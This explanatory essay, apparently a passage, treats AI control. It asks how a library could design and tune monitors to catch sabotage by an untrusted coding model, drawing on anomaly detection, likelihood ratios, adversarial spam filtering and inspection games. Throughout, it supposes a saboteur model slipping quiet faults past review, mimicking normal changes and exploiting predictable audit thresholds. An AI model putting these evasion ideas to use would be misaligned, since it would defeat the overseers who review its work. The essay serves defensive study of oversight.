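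Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such favourable conditions may explain why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. The library may have them for the password change, since edits to the password code are far from ordinary reminder work on most sensible measures of distance. It lacks them for the quiet change. A single character can separate a correct line from a faulty one, so any distance threshold large enough to be useful would let both through.

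### Harmless oddities and ordinary-looking harm

The practical evidence points to the same two weaknesses. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined detectors built on classifiers, models that sort inputs into known categories. Such a detector typically measures how uncertain the classification is, or how far the classifier's internal representation of an input is from those of its training inputs. Li and colleagues object that an ordinary input can be hard to classify and an unusual one can be easy.

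Photographs that show several objects can cause the false alarms. They come from the same collection as the classifier's training data, but the classifier's confidence is low because more than one label fits. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with real outliers, the detectors ranked the outlier as more suspicious only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

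The library would have this problem in the week it replaced its database. Suppose the work produces 60 harmless changes unlike anything in the record, and all of them score higher than the password change. The password change then ranks 61st, and the programmers can review only 20 changes, so nobody opens it even though the monitor has given it the same high score as in any other week.

Popular methods for detecting outliers have missed most of them in tests. Across 14 image models, detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty missed over 60 per cent of outliers on average, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. When Li and colleagues tested a text model that judged how two sentences relate, the detectors missed more than 92 per cent of examples from each of two other datasets. Flagging 5 per cent of the examples at random would have missed 95 per cent. These percentages don't apply to the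 library's monitor, which does a different job. But the detectors missed these outliers even though nobody had designed them to evade detection, as an untrusted model might design its changes.

A larger audit budget would do little to catch a quiet change with a middling score. If half of the week's 1,000 changes score higher, the programmers would have to review about 500 changes to reach it, which is 25 times their budget.

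A classifier also may not learn distinctions that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal features could be used to detect pictures of dogs. A standard distance measure ranked a dog as more unusual than a normal picture only 53.7 per cent of the time, because the training hadn't required the classifier to tell dogs from cats. Larger models did better, but improved slowly on difficult cases. Choosing the features that best revealed one kind of outlier improved detection of that kind but often worsened detection of others.

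A more accurate model of normal behaviour does not always detect more abnormal behaviour. Li and colleagues consider normal values centred on 0 and abnormal values centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true model of the normal values scores each value by its distance from 0, and it gives a random abnormal value a higher score than a random normal one 85.5 per cent of the time. A false model that places the centre of the normal values far below 0 gives larger values higher scores, and it ranks the two correctly 92.1 per cent of the time. It does better because abnormal values happen to be larger on average. A monitor that also has a model of the adversary can use such a difference deliberately, by comparing how well the normal model and the adversary model each explain an action.

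Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with images. They treated an existing image model as the true source of normal pictures and partly trained a second model on 40,000 samples from it. The second model was less accurate, but it ranked photographs of celebrities as more unusual than normal pictures 98 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the true model.

### Looking inside the untrusted model

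A change can look ordinary and still come from an unusual computation. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same procedure to the untrusted model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. Developers record this activity on tasks they trust, work out what is normal, and flag later tasks where the activity departs from it. The method doesn't require an explanation of what a departure means or why an adversary would cause it, so it is compatible with the restriction. It requires access to the model's internals, which a library that rents its model from another company may not have.

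Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a wide range of internal features and scoring rules on deliberately "quirky" models. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes ones will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

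Because of that unevenness, the library would have to find out whether a detector works on its own model and its own kind of task, which it can't do without examples of that model misbehaving. Le Lan and Dinh's result also applies to any score based on the density of internal activity, without the reservation about text, because internal activity consists of continuous numbers.

An untrusted model may have pursued a hidden aim during the supposedly trusted tasks. The record of normal activity would then include the computation behind that aim, and later sabotage might not depart from it. The library could limit its record to tasks whose results programmers had checked line by line, but that sample would be small and probably consist of simple tasks, so more difficult honest work might look anomalous.

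## Scoring actions with a model of the adversary

An anomaly score uses only p(x), the probability of a change x in normal work. Adversarially informed scoring also uses q(x), the library's estimate of the probability that a saboteur would submit the change. The suspicion score is the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). A ratio of 50 means a saboteur would submit such a change 50 times as often as an honest author.

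### Spending false alarms where they catch the most

Suppose the library sorts the changes for reminder tasks into five kinds. It knows from its records how common each kind is in honest work, and it guesses how common each would be in a saboteur's work.

| Kind of change | Honest work, p | Sabotage, q | q/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain edit to the reminder code | 88.1% | 30% | 0.34 |
| Reminder code, with a check on a date deleted | 1.9% | 50% | 26 |
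| Settings file as well | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| Password code as well | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Anything else | 0.9% | 1% | 1.1 |

The programmers can flag at most 2 per cent of harmless changes. Flagging every change of one kind adds p to the false alarm rate and q to the detection rate, so the library should start with the kinds that offer the most detection per false alarm. Password edits and deleted checks together make up exactly 2 per cent of harmless changes and 60 per cent of the sabotage. An anomaly score flags the rarest kinds first. Password edits and miscellaneous changes take up 1 per cent, which leaves room for just over half of the deleted checks, and the score detects about 37 per cent of the sabotage.

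In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, the one that flags the actions with the highest q(x)/p(x) has the highest detection rate. The proof of their lemma is an exchange argument. Let c be the ratio at which flagging stops. Any other rule with the same false-alarm rate must drop some actions with ratios above c and flag others below c with the same total p. Each unit of p it drops contributed at least c units of detection, and each unit it adds contributes at most c, so the exchange can't raise the detection rate.

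The library can rank the changes without knowing how common sabotage is. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) point out in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that if a share α of actions is harmful, the probability that a given action is harmful is αq/(αq + (1 − α)p), which rises with q/p whatever α is. The share does affect how often the programmers find sabotage. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, a password edit has a 9.1 per cent chance of being sabotage and a deleted check 2.6 per cent, so most reviews turn up nothing even with the best possible score.

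*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the likelihood ratio also maximises the chance that a random harmful action scores higher than a random harmless one. This explains why a false model of normal behaviour did better than the true one in Li and colleagues' example. The false model happened to rank values in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so no score could have done better.

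### The adversary hidden in an anomaly score

An anomaly score doesn't include q, but using one still involves an assumption about the adversary. Järve and colleagues show that if harmful actions are spread evenly over everything an author could submit, q is constant and the ratio is proportional to 1/p. Ranking by the ratio is then the same as ranking by −log p, so anomaly scoring is the best possible method against a saboteur who picks changes without regard to how ordinary they look.

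A careful saboteur's actions could be suspicious because they look too average. In a toy case from *FLatS* (2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, 0 is more common than 1 in normal data, yet the likelihood ratio of abnormal to normal is 10 at 0 and practically zero (10·e^−49.5) at 1. Abnormal values produce these ratios if they cluster around 0 ten times as tightly as normal ones do. A saboteur trying hard to look average could produce similar clustering.

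Writing down q also removes the dependence on scale that Le Lan and Dinh found. A change of scale divides p and q by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels in the ratio q(x)/p(x). Suppose sabotage takes an average of 60 minutes to write, with q(x) = (1/60)e^(−x/60), while honest changes average 20 minutes as before. The ratio is then 2.5 for the 60-minute change and 0.34 for the 1-minute change, whether the library records minutes, their logarithms or cumulative probabilities. These ratios still depend on the 60-minute average, a guess that the library has to justify.

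### A right guess and a wrong one

The value of a guess is easiest to see in an example where everything can be calculated. Suppose the monitor measures several independent features of each change, scaled so that in honest work each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sabotage raises the mean of one feature to 2 and changes nothing else. The library accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

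If the library has guessed that the saboteur shifts the first feature, x₁, the likelihood ratio is e^(2x₁ − 2). This depends only on x₁ and rises with it, so the informed score ranks changes exactly as x₁ does. One honest change in 100 has x₁ above 2.33. A harmful change has x₁ above 2.33 if the random part of x₁ exceeds 0.33, which happens 37 per cent of the time.

The anomaly score, −log p(x), rises with the sum of the squared features. With two features, a threshold of 9.21 on this sum flags 1 per cent of honest changes and 20 per cent of harmful ones. With 100 features, the sum for honest changes averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and the sabotage adds only 4 on average. The threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest changes rises to 135.8, and the detection rate falls to about 2 per cent. Statisticians face the same difficulty whenever they test whether data fit a distribution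 without specifying an alternative. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) notes that such tests are weak against small departures except in a limited number of directions.

If the saboteur shifts the second feature instead, the harmful changes are indistinguishable from honest ones in x₁, so the informed score flags 1 per cent of them, the same as random selection would. The anomaly score treats all features alike, so it still detects 20 per cent, or 2 per cent when there are 100 features.

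How accurate the guess must be depends on the number of features. With two features, the informed score catches more sabotage on average only if the feature listed in the library is the right one more than about 54 per cent of the time. With 100 features, 3 per cent is enough. Code has far more than 100 features that could matter, which is a strong argument for guessing even if the guesses are poor.

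Some wrong guesses also harm detection far more than others. If the shift is 3 instead of 2, ranking by x₁ is still best, so the wrong guess about size does no harm. If the saboteur lowers x₁ by 2 instead of raising it, the informed score catches fewer than one harmful change in 100,000, far worse than chance.

### Several possible adversaries

The lemma applies to a single q, but the library is not designed for one particular saboteur. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a paper on searches for new particles in physics, notes that no single score is best against every alternative in a range.

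One option is for the library to give a weight to each adversary it can anticipate and use the weighted average q(x) = w₁q₁(x) + w₂q₂(x) + … in the ratio. By the lemma, this gives the highest weighted average of the detection rates. *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2025) mentions the same method for replacing many alternative hypotheses with one.

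A mixed score is a special case of this. Järve and colleagues' result lets the library treat an anomaly score as the ratio for a saboteur who picks changes at random. The library can add that saboteur to the list with its own weight, so a change scores high if it matches a known method or is very improbable. A cruder way to mix the scores is to allot half of the false alarms to each. The table compares that split with two pure scores, and with a rule that treats every feature as equally suspect and flags a change when its highest feature is high enough.

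| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Expected feature, of 2 | Other feature, of 2 | Expected feature, of 100 | Other feature, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed score | 37% | 1% | 37% | 1% |
| Anomaly score | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Half the alarms on each | 29% | 15% | 29% | 2% |
| Highest single feature | 29% | 29% | 5% | 5% |

When the guess is right, the informed score loses surprisingly little from having its alarms halved, because its first few alarms are the most useful. Splitting the alarms with the anomaly score also protects well against a wrong guess when there are two features, but hardly at all when there are 100, because the anomaly score itself gives little protection in that case. With 100 features, suspecting every feature does better than the split, but it reaches only 5 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a correct guess.

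The other approach guards against the worst case by choosing the score with the highest minimum detection rate across the adversaries on the list. In the example, this gives the same score as equal weights, because all the adversaries are equally hard to detect. When some are harder to detect than others, it concentrates on the hardest. A library that guards against the worst case might be sure of catching password changes at least as often as quiet ones, but perhaps no more often. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, object to worst-case tests because a test built for the hardest alternative need not use the extra clues that an easier one leaves.

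Saha and Ramdas propose a test that starts with a model of normal behaviour and an allowance for error in that model. It estimates the alternative, q, from the observations so far and multiplies up the evidence until there is enough to raise an alarm. They also show that the average loss of log evidence per observation from using a wrong q is at most the relative entropy between the true alternative and the assumed one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The loss reaches this limit in the Gaussian example, where the relative entropy is 4. A harmful change adds 2 to the log ratio on average if the library has the right feature, but subtracts 2 if it has the wrong one, exactly as a harmless change does, so the loss is also 4.

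Such a test is guaranteed to discover the library's saboteur only if the observations keep coming from one fixed alternative that lies outside the allowance for error. If the library allows for probabilities that are off by one percentage point, the test treats the work of a model that sabotages fewer than 1 per cent of its changes as normal, so it learns nothing from a saboteur that acts once a month.

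Experiments show that a detector trained on a narrow guess about anomalies can miss other kinds. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) describes a detector for images of coloured digits, where red digits and the digit one counted as normal. The detector scored 98 on the anomalies when trained against a broad set of outside images, but 75 when trained against blue anomalies only, apparently because it had learned to look for blue. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that training on anomalies that resembled normal data improved detection of similar anomalies but caused the largest losses on unfamiliar ones. Examples of quiet changes resemble normal data very closely, so a monitor trained on a few of them may become worse at detecting everything else.

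A description of the kind of harm may be more useful than a handful of examples. *ADBench* (2022), a large comparison of anomaly detection methods, concludes that knowing the type of anomaly may help more than having labels for some of the anomalies.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports that training image classifiers to resist several kinds of manipulation at once involves a clear trade-off and takes computation in proportion to the number of kinds. Training on the average attack gave very similar results to training on the worst one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that neither simple approach reliably minimised the worst case.

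### A spam filter that expects to be fooled

So far q has been a guess. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) showed in *Adversarial Classification* how to calculate it from what the adversary wants. They treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own gains and losses.

The filter starts as naive Bayes, which was the standard method at the time. It weights each word by the logarithm of how many times more common the word is in spam than in honest mail, and blocks a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. This is already a likelihood-ratio test, but its q is estimated from spam that nobody has disguised.

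The spammer knows all the weights. Each alteration to a message carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the set of alterations with the lowest combined penalty that brings the message's total weight below the threshold. A message that gets through is worth 20, so the spammer alters it only if the combined penalty is less than 20. Otherwise, the spammer sends it unchanged.

The filter then replies by working backwards from each message it receives. It adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one:

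q_A(x′) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have left it unchanged. Suppose honest mail produces a certain message 4 times in a million and undisguised spam produces it once in a million. The original filter lets it through because its ratio is only 0.25. Now suppose the spammer would also turn other messages, with a combined probability of 30 in a million, into this one. Honest senders don't disguise anything, so p stays at 4 in a million and the ratio rises to 31/4, or 7.75.

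Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on two collections of email. Ling-Spam held 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and Email-Data held 642 honest messages and 789 spam messages. In one setting, the spammer could add words and lost 1 point for each. In another, the penalty depended on the length of the added words, which allowed about 200 added characters. In the last, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, again losing 1 point for each. The filter gained 1 point for each correct decision, lost 1 for each spam message it let through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each honest message it blocked, depending on the run.

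The table gives the results on Ling-Spam with the penalty of 10. The average utilities, which cannot exceed 1, are calculated from the researchers' error counts.

| Setting | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, anticipating filter | Utility, ordinary filter | Utility, anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not applicable | 0.93 | not applicable |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
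| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message when the spammer could add words. Its utility stayed at 0.66 only because five messages in six were honest. On Email-Data, where most messages were spam, its utility under attack fell below zero. The advantage of anticipating evasion grew with the penalty for blocking honest mail. With a penalty of 1,000 and added words, the ordinary filter's utility was 0.32 and the anticipating filter's was 0.89. The ordinary filter still blocked one honest message, which accounts for the wider gap, while the anticipating filter blocked none.

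This is the library's most direct evidence that a ban on thinking about evasion could make monitors miss sabotage. The ordinary filter resembles a monitor that has information about past sabotage but is not allowed to predict how a saboteur would respond to being watched. The ordinary filter caught none of the 481 messages, while the filter that anticipated evasion caught 388, or 81 per cent. These figures overstate the benefit of anticipation, because the second filter had exact information about the spammer's prices, reward and reasoning, and the spammer behaved just as the filter predicted.

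A less prominent result in the same paper supports the restriction. Dalvi and colleagues trained a new naive Bayes filter on the disguised messages, using the anticipating filter's decisions as labels, and it performed about as well as the anticipating filter. The new filter contained no model of the spammer, so that model was needed only to produce the training labels.

### If the spammer moves again

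Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side adapts once. The spammer disguises messages to get past a filter that doesn't account for disguises, and the filter's designer then adjusts it to catch that spammer. This let them avoid the much harder problem of finding an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

The assumption implies that the spammer would never send an undisguised message that the original filter would block and that the spammer could easily disguise. The formula therefore sets q_A to zero for such a message, and the anticipating filter lets it through. This is partly why the anticipating filter blocked so little honest mail. But the ordinary filter had caught 387 undisguised spam messages, all of which the spammer could have disguised by adding words. If the spammer stopped disguising them, the anticipating filter would let all 387 through.

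A monitor can make the same mistake. If it assigns zero probability to a competent saboteur openly editing the password code, it will give the password change a score of zero. A mixed score avoids this by keeping some weight on the possibility that the saboteur is clumsy.

Dalvi and colleagues continued the game for more rounds, with the spammer treating the current filter as naive Bayes in each one. In the setting where spammers add words, the game never stabilized. Words typical of legitimate mail stopped working once spammers had used them heavily, so spammers dropped them. A round later the words again suggested legitimate mail, so spammers resumed using them, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. The filter still did better in every round than one that ignored the spammer.

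The assumption of full knowledge also drew criticism. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to suppose that an attacker knows the filter perfectly, and studied how much an attacker could learn about one. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, addressed the filter's uncertainty about the spammer's aims and beliefs. Their filter simulates many random spammers, each with its own rewards, costs and expectations, and calculates the best disguise for each. The share of simulated spammers that choose a given disguise becomes its probability. This is the same averaging method as before, except that the adversaries' behavior is calculated rather than guessed.

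They tested it on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with a spammer who could add at most one word. When the spammer behaved as expected, a filter that treated the spammer's beliefs as known did about as well as one that allowed for slight uncertainty, and allowing for too much uncertainty made the results worse. When the spammer's beliefs differed greatly from those expected, the filter that allowed for uncertainty did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89 per cent, or above 87 per cent when the beliefs varied in a way it hadn't allowed for.

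That result is encouraging, but the experiment varied only what the spammer believed. The disguise was still to add one word. The method also requires a list of possible disguises, which nobody can write for code. Even for spam, the list would have 2⁵⁴ entries, or about 18 quadrillion, if the spammer could add or remove any of the 54 words in the test.

### Putting the question to a language model

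A language model can roughly substitute for the list, because it can suggest what a saboteur might do without first listing every possible action. If the library asks the model "Is this unusual?", it learns about p, and if it asks "What would someone hiding harm do here?", it learns about q, the other part of the ratio.

The password change should score high on either question. The quiet change probably scores low on the first, because its lines are ordinary and in the expected place. The second question prompts the monitor to check what each line would allow and who would benefit, so it may detect the fault if it looks for the right kind. If it focuses on the wrong kind, it may miss an oddity that it would have caught with the first question, much as the informed score missed the second feature.

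Asking only the second question would also be a mistake. In the table of five kinds of change, a saboteur submits a plain edit 30 per cent of the time and a password edit 10 per cent of the time. A monitor that scored changes only by how often a saboteur submits them would rank plain edits as more suspicious than password edits, even though plain edits make up 88 per cent of honest work. The monitor also has to consider how often an honest author would submit the same kind of change. Its probabilities don't have to be accurate, but it has to judge every change in the week by the same standard.

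A monitor that may recognise sabotage but may not search for evasion plans can still use the likelihood ratio, taking q from known cases. Dalvi and colleagues' filter calculated the adversary's best reply to it, which this monitor can't do. Relying on known cases loses little if the untrusted model behaves like past saboteurs, but could lose most of the detection rate if the model adapts to the monitor. A monitor that may check only whether a change is unusual can't use q at all, so it loses the 37 per cent in the Gaussian example.

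An unrestricted monitor can still hedge against a wrong guess about the saboteur's methods. The library could spend ten of its 20 weekly reviews on the changes that best fit those methods and ten on the changes that are most unusual. In the Gaussian example, an equal split lowered the detection rate from 37 to 29 per cent when the guess was right. Whether the hedge justifies the lower detection rate depends on how varied the library's honest work is, since reviews of unusual changes caught almost nothing with 100 features.

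## Setting the alarm threshold against an adversary who knows it

A suspicion score only ranks changes, so the library still has to set a threshold above which a programmer reviews a change. Sabotage is rare, so nearly every change above the threshold will be harmless. An untrusted model that knows the threshold can also choose changes that score below it.

### Most alerts are false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how the rarity of intrusions reduces the share of alarms that are real. He imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, 58 per cent of its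 alarms would still be real, so the share depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the library's changes is harmful. In the Gaussian example, the score based on a correct guess about the saboteur had a detection rate of 37 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, while the anomaly score with 100 features had a detection rate of 2 per cent. At these rates, the better score produces about 100 false alerts and 0.37 real ones for every 10,000 changes, so about one alert in 270 is real. If the programmers check ten alerts a week and spend 20 minutes on each, they need 90 hours over 27 weeks to find one harmful change, and on average 1.7 others go live in the meantime. With the anomaly score, one alert in 5,000 is real, and finding one harmful change takes nearly ten years.

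Few people would still be reading carefully by then. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. A programmer who has opened 269 harmless changes may well skim the next one. If the programmer recognises only half of the harmful changes that the monitor flags, the library catches about 18 per cent of all harmful changes, not 37. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

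The low base rate can also make a poor monitor look good. With the better score, 99.994 per cent of the changes that the monitor does not flag are harmless, but without a monitor the figure would still be 99.99 per cent. The figure is high mostly because sabotage is rare, so it is weak evidence that the monitor works.

### What the audit budget buys

The library can review only 20 of 1,000 changes, so it sets its threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. The table shows the detection rate at this and other false-alarm rates in the Gaussian example with 100 features.

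| Reviews per 1,000 changes | Detection rate, correct guess about the saboteur | Detection rate, anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 2% |
| 20 | 48% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 9% |
| 100 | 76% | 16% |

To reach 37 per cent with the anomaly score, the library would have to review about 270 changes in every 1,000, which is 27 times as many as with the correct guess and more than any library could manage. Stating the loss in reviews helps anyone deciding on the restriction, because it shows how many programmers it would take to make up for what the monitor is not allowed to consider.

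### Repeated attempts

A saboteur who needs several harmful changes has to get each one past the monitor. At a detection rate of 37 per cent, the chance that five independent attempts all pass is 0.63⁵, or about 10 per cent. At a rate of 2 per cent, it is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. On average, the saboteur gets 1.7 changes through before the first detection at the 37 per cent rate, and 49 at the 2 per cent rate.

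Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. If all five changes contain the same kind of fault, and the monitor either always or never detects that kind, all five pass 63 per cent of the time. If the library retires the model at the first detection, a saboteur that is caught can make no more attempts, which gives it a reason to be careful.

### A game between the library and the saboteur

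Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter each adapt once. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, looked for an equilibrium instead.

In their game, someone submits an action v. With probability p this is an adversary, who chooses v deliberately. Otherwise v comes from a known distribution of normal behaviour. The defender chooses which actions to flag. The adversary's payoff is

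U_A = R(v) − c_d if the defender flags v, and R(v) if not.

R(v) is the reward from the action, which the adversary keeps even when caught. The cost of detection, c_d, stands for the future attacks that the adversary can no longer make. The defender's payoff is

U_D = −U_A − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · F,

where F is the false-alarm rate and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of honest actions for each adversarial one.

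Both sides usually have to randomise. If the defender always flags the same actions, the adversary switches to the most rewarding unflagged action, which the defender then wants to flag. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only rules of the form "flag every action with a reward of at least t" and choosing t at random. For n actions there are 2ⁿ possible rules, but at most n + 1 of this form. The probability of each threshold is the gap between its reward and the next lower one, divided by the detection penalty c_d, except at the ends of the range in use. In one of their simulations, rewards rose from 0 to 100 in steps of 1 and the detection penalty was 120, so each threshold inside the range had a probability of 1/120.

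The adversary imitates normal behaviour, but only among the most rewarding actions. Wherever detection is uncertain, it uses each action in proportion to how often honest people use it.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose the library sorts changes to its software into three kinds. Routine edits make up 85 per cent of honest changes and would be worth 1 to a saboteur. Edits to the code for readers' accounts make up 10 per cent and would be worth 3. Edits to the help pages make up 5 per cent and would be worth nothing. The saboteur loses 4 if detected, and the library loses 2 for each false alarm. The saboteur is present with probability 0.1, so there are nine honest changes for each of the saboteur's.

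At equilibrium, the library flags account edits with probability (3 − 1)/4, or one half. An account edit then earns the saboteur 3 − 4 × ½ = 1 on average, the same as a routine edit that nobody flags. The saboteur submits account edits 45 per cent of the time and routine edits the rest, because at that share the library does equally well whether or not it flags account edits. If it flagged them all, it would lose 9 × 2 × 0.10 = 1.8 to false alarms and gain 4 times the share of account edits in the saboteur's work, which is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. If the saboteur submitted account edits more often, the library would flag them all.

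The library gains too little from flagging some routine edits as well to try to push the saboteur's payoff below 1. If it flags 1 per cent of them, it loses 0.153 to false alarms and reduces the saboteur's payoff by at most 0.04.

| The library flags | False-alarm rate | Saboteur earns | Library's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 3 | −3.0 |
| Help-page edits, the rarest kind | 5% | 3 | −3.9 |
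| Every account edit | 10% | 1 | −2.8 |
| Half of account edits, at random | 5% | 1 | −1.9 |
| Everything | 100% | −1 | −17.0 |

A monitor that flags only the rarest kind of change has the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate as the equilibrium rule, but it lets the saboteur earn 3. It is worse than no monitor, because the library has to review changes that no saboteur would submit. Flagging every account edit limits the saboteur to 1 but causes twice as many false alarms as necessary.

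The saboteur may know that the library flags half of all account edits, but it must not be able to predict which half, so the random numbers have to come from somewhere the untrusted model can't reach. If that holds, the library can expect at least −1.9 whatever the saboteur does, even if the saboteur doesn't calculate anything. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the equilibrium strategy gives this kind of guarantee in general.

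Keeping the method itself secret helps less over time. In another of their simulations, the defender secretly began using a second feature and did considerably better. Once the attacker knew about it, the defender still did better than with one feature, but lost most of the gain. A library that relies on an undisclosed check should expect the same when the untrusted model finds out about it.

### Scoring by possible damage

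To play this game, the library needs to know what the saboteur wants, but not how the saboteur would hide it. This helps a restricted monitor, which is barred from reasoning about evasion but not about damage. The monitor may estimate the worst consequence of a change if the change were wrong, which is also worth estimating for honest mistakes. Even the strictest version of the restriction allows a rough estimate from fixed rules, such as counting how many readers' records a piece of code can reach.

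The equilibrium also explains why the library can use damage in place of a model of the adversary. The likelihood ratio q/p is 0.45/0.10 = 4.5 for account edits, 0.65 for routine edits and 0 for help-page edits, so it ranks the edits in the same order as the rewards. Suppose there were two kinds of account edit with equal rewards, making up 8 and 2 per cent of honest work. The saboteur would submit them 36 and 9 per cent of the time. Both would have a ratio of 4.5, so even detailed knowledge of the saboteur's habits would give the library no reason to treat them differently.

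In this example, scoring by damage recovers everything that the anomaly score lost. The library would recover less with its budget of 20 reviews a week. Of its 1,000 weekly changes, 100 are account edits, so flagging half of them would take 50 reviews. With 20, the library can flag one in five, and the saboteur earns 3 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.2. A finer scale of damage would probably help, since an edit to the password check can do more harm than one to the colour of the login button.

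The base rate is a problem here too, because a probability of 0.1 that the saboteur is at work is very high. If it were one in 10,000, flagging account edits would be worthwhile only if one detection justified about 1,000 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, reviewing those alarms would take a programmer about 333 hours. A library might well spend that time to prevent a leak of its readers' records, but not to prevent a few wrong reminders.

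### Payoffs that nobody knows exactly

The assumption that a saboteur keeps the reward even when caught fits a fake news story, which has already spread by the time anyone removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues concede that it doesn't fit spam, because nobody reads a message the filter has blocked. It doesn't fit the library either, which holds back flagged changes until a programmer has seen them.

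Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, call the assumption unreasonable for many applications, such as bank fraud. In their version, the adversary's gain from an undetected action and its loss from a detected one can be any two numbers. If G is the most that the defender lets the adversary earn on average, the defender flags each action with probability

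(gain if missed − G) / (gain if missed + loss if caught),

or never, if this is negative. When a flagged account edit earns nothing and still costs the saboteur 4, the probability is (3 − 1)/(3 + 4), or 29 per cent. Holding changes back therefore cuts the necessary reviews from 50 a week to about 29.

Roussillon and Loiseau also allow for several types of adversary with different aims. The defender knows only how likely each type is, and flags an action as often as the most demanding type requires. Suppose a second saboteur, as likely as the first, wants to deface the help pages. Its payoff would be 3 for help-page edits, 1 for routine edits and 0 for account edits. Under the original payoffs, the library now flags half of the help-page edits as well as half of the account edits, and its false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent. So each further aim that the library takes seriously adds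 some reviews. But there are far fewer things someone might want from a library than ways to hide a fault in code.

They illustrate the method with 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. The fraudster gains the amount of the transaction if the bank misses it and nothing otherwise, and a false alarm costs the bank a fixed fraction of the amount. The bank flags a €700 transaction about nine times in ten when that fraction is 0.6 per cent, and about one time in ten when it is 7.4 per cent. By their formula, the fraudster earns on average about €70 per attempt in the first case and about €630 in the second.

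Their training method learns from labelled examples instead of relying on an estimate of how often honest people make each kind of transaction, but it still needs the gains and losses for each example. A bank can get these from the amount of the transaction, but a code change has no such amount.

### Deterring a saboteur

Both games assume that the adversary wants to avoid being caught. If the penalty for detection were less than 2, the saboteur would gain more from an account edit than from a routine edit, even if the library flagged every account edit. A model that its developers are about to replace might be in this position, because it has few future attempts to lose. It is also far from clear that a language model would consistently treat detection as a penalty.

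The theory of inspection games deals with this question directly. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone with some incentive to break the rules is following them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and describes uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

In the simple case of ticket checks, Avenhaus (2004) shows in *Applications of Inspection Games* that the transport company should check a passenger with probability f/b, where f is the fare and b is the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, it checks one passenger in 20, so dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. If each check costs €1, one passenger in 60 travels without a ticket at equilibrium, and the fines exactly pay for the checks. Munich's actual checking rate roughly matched the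 formula, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. Random checks are much less useful against people who can anticipate them, or against a model that can tell which of its changes a programmer will read.

Avenhaus reports the same pattern in arms control as in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues. Inspectors should put the most effort where violators would gain the most, and violations concentrate there too. He also accounts for false alarms, which harm both sides. If the inspector can only choose whether to inspect, perfect compliance can't last, because inspecting someone who always complies produces only false alarms. The inspector would therefore stop, and the other side would then gain by breaking the rules.

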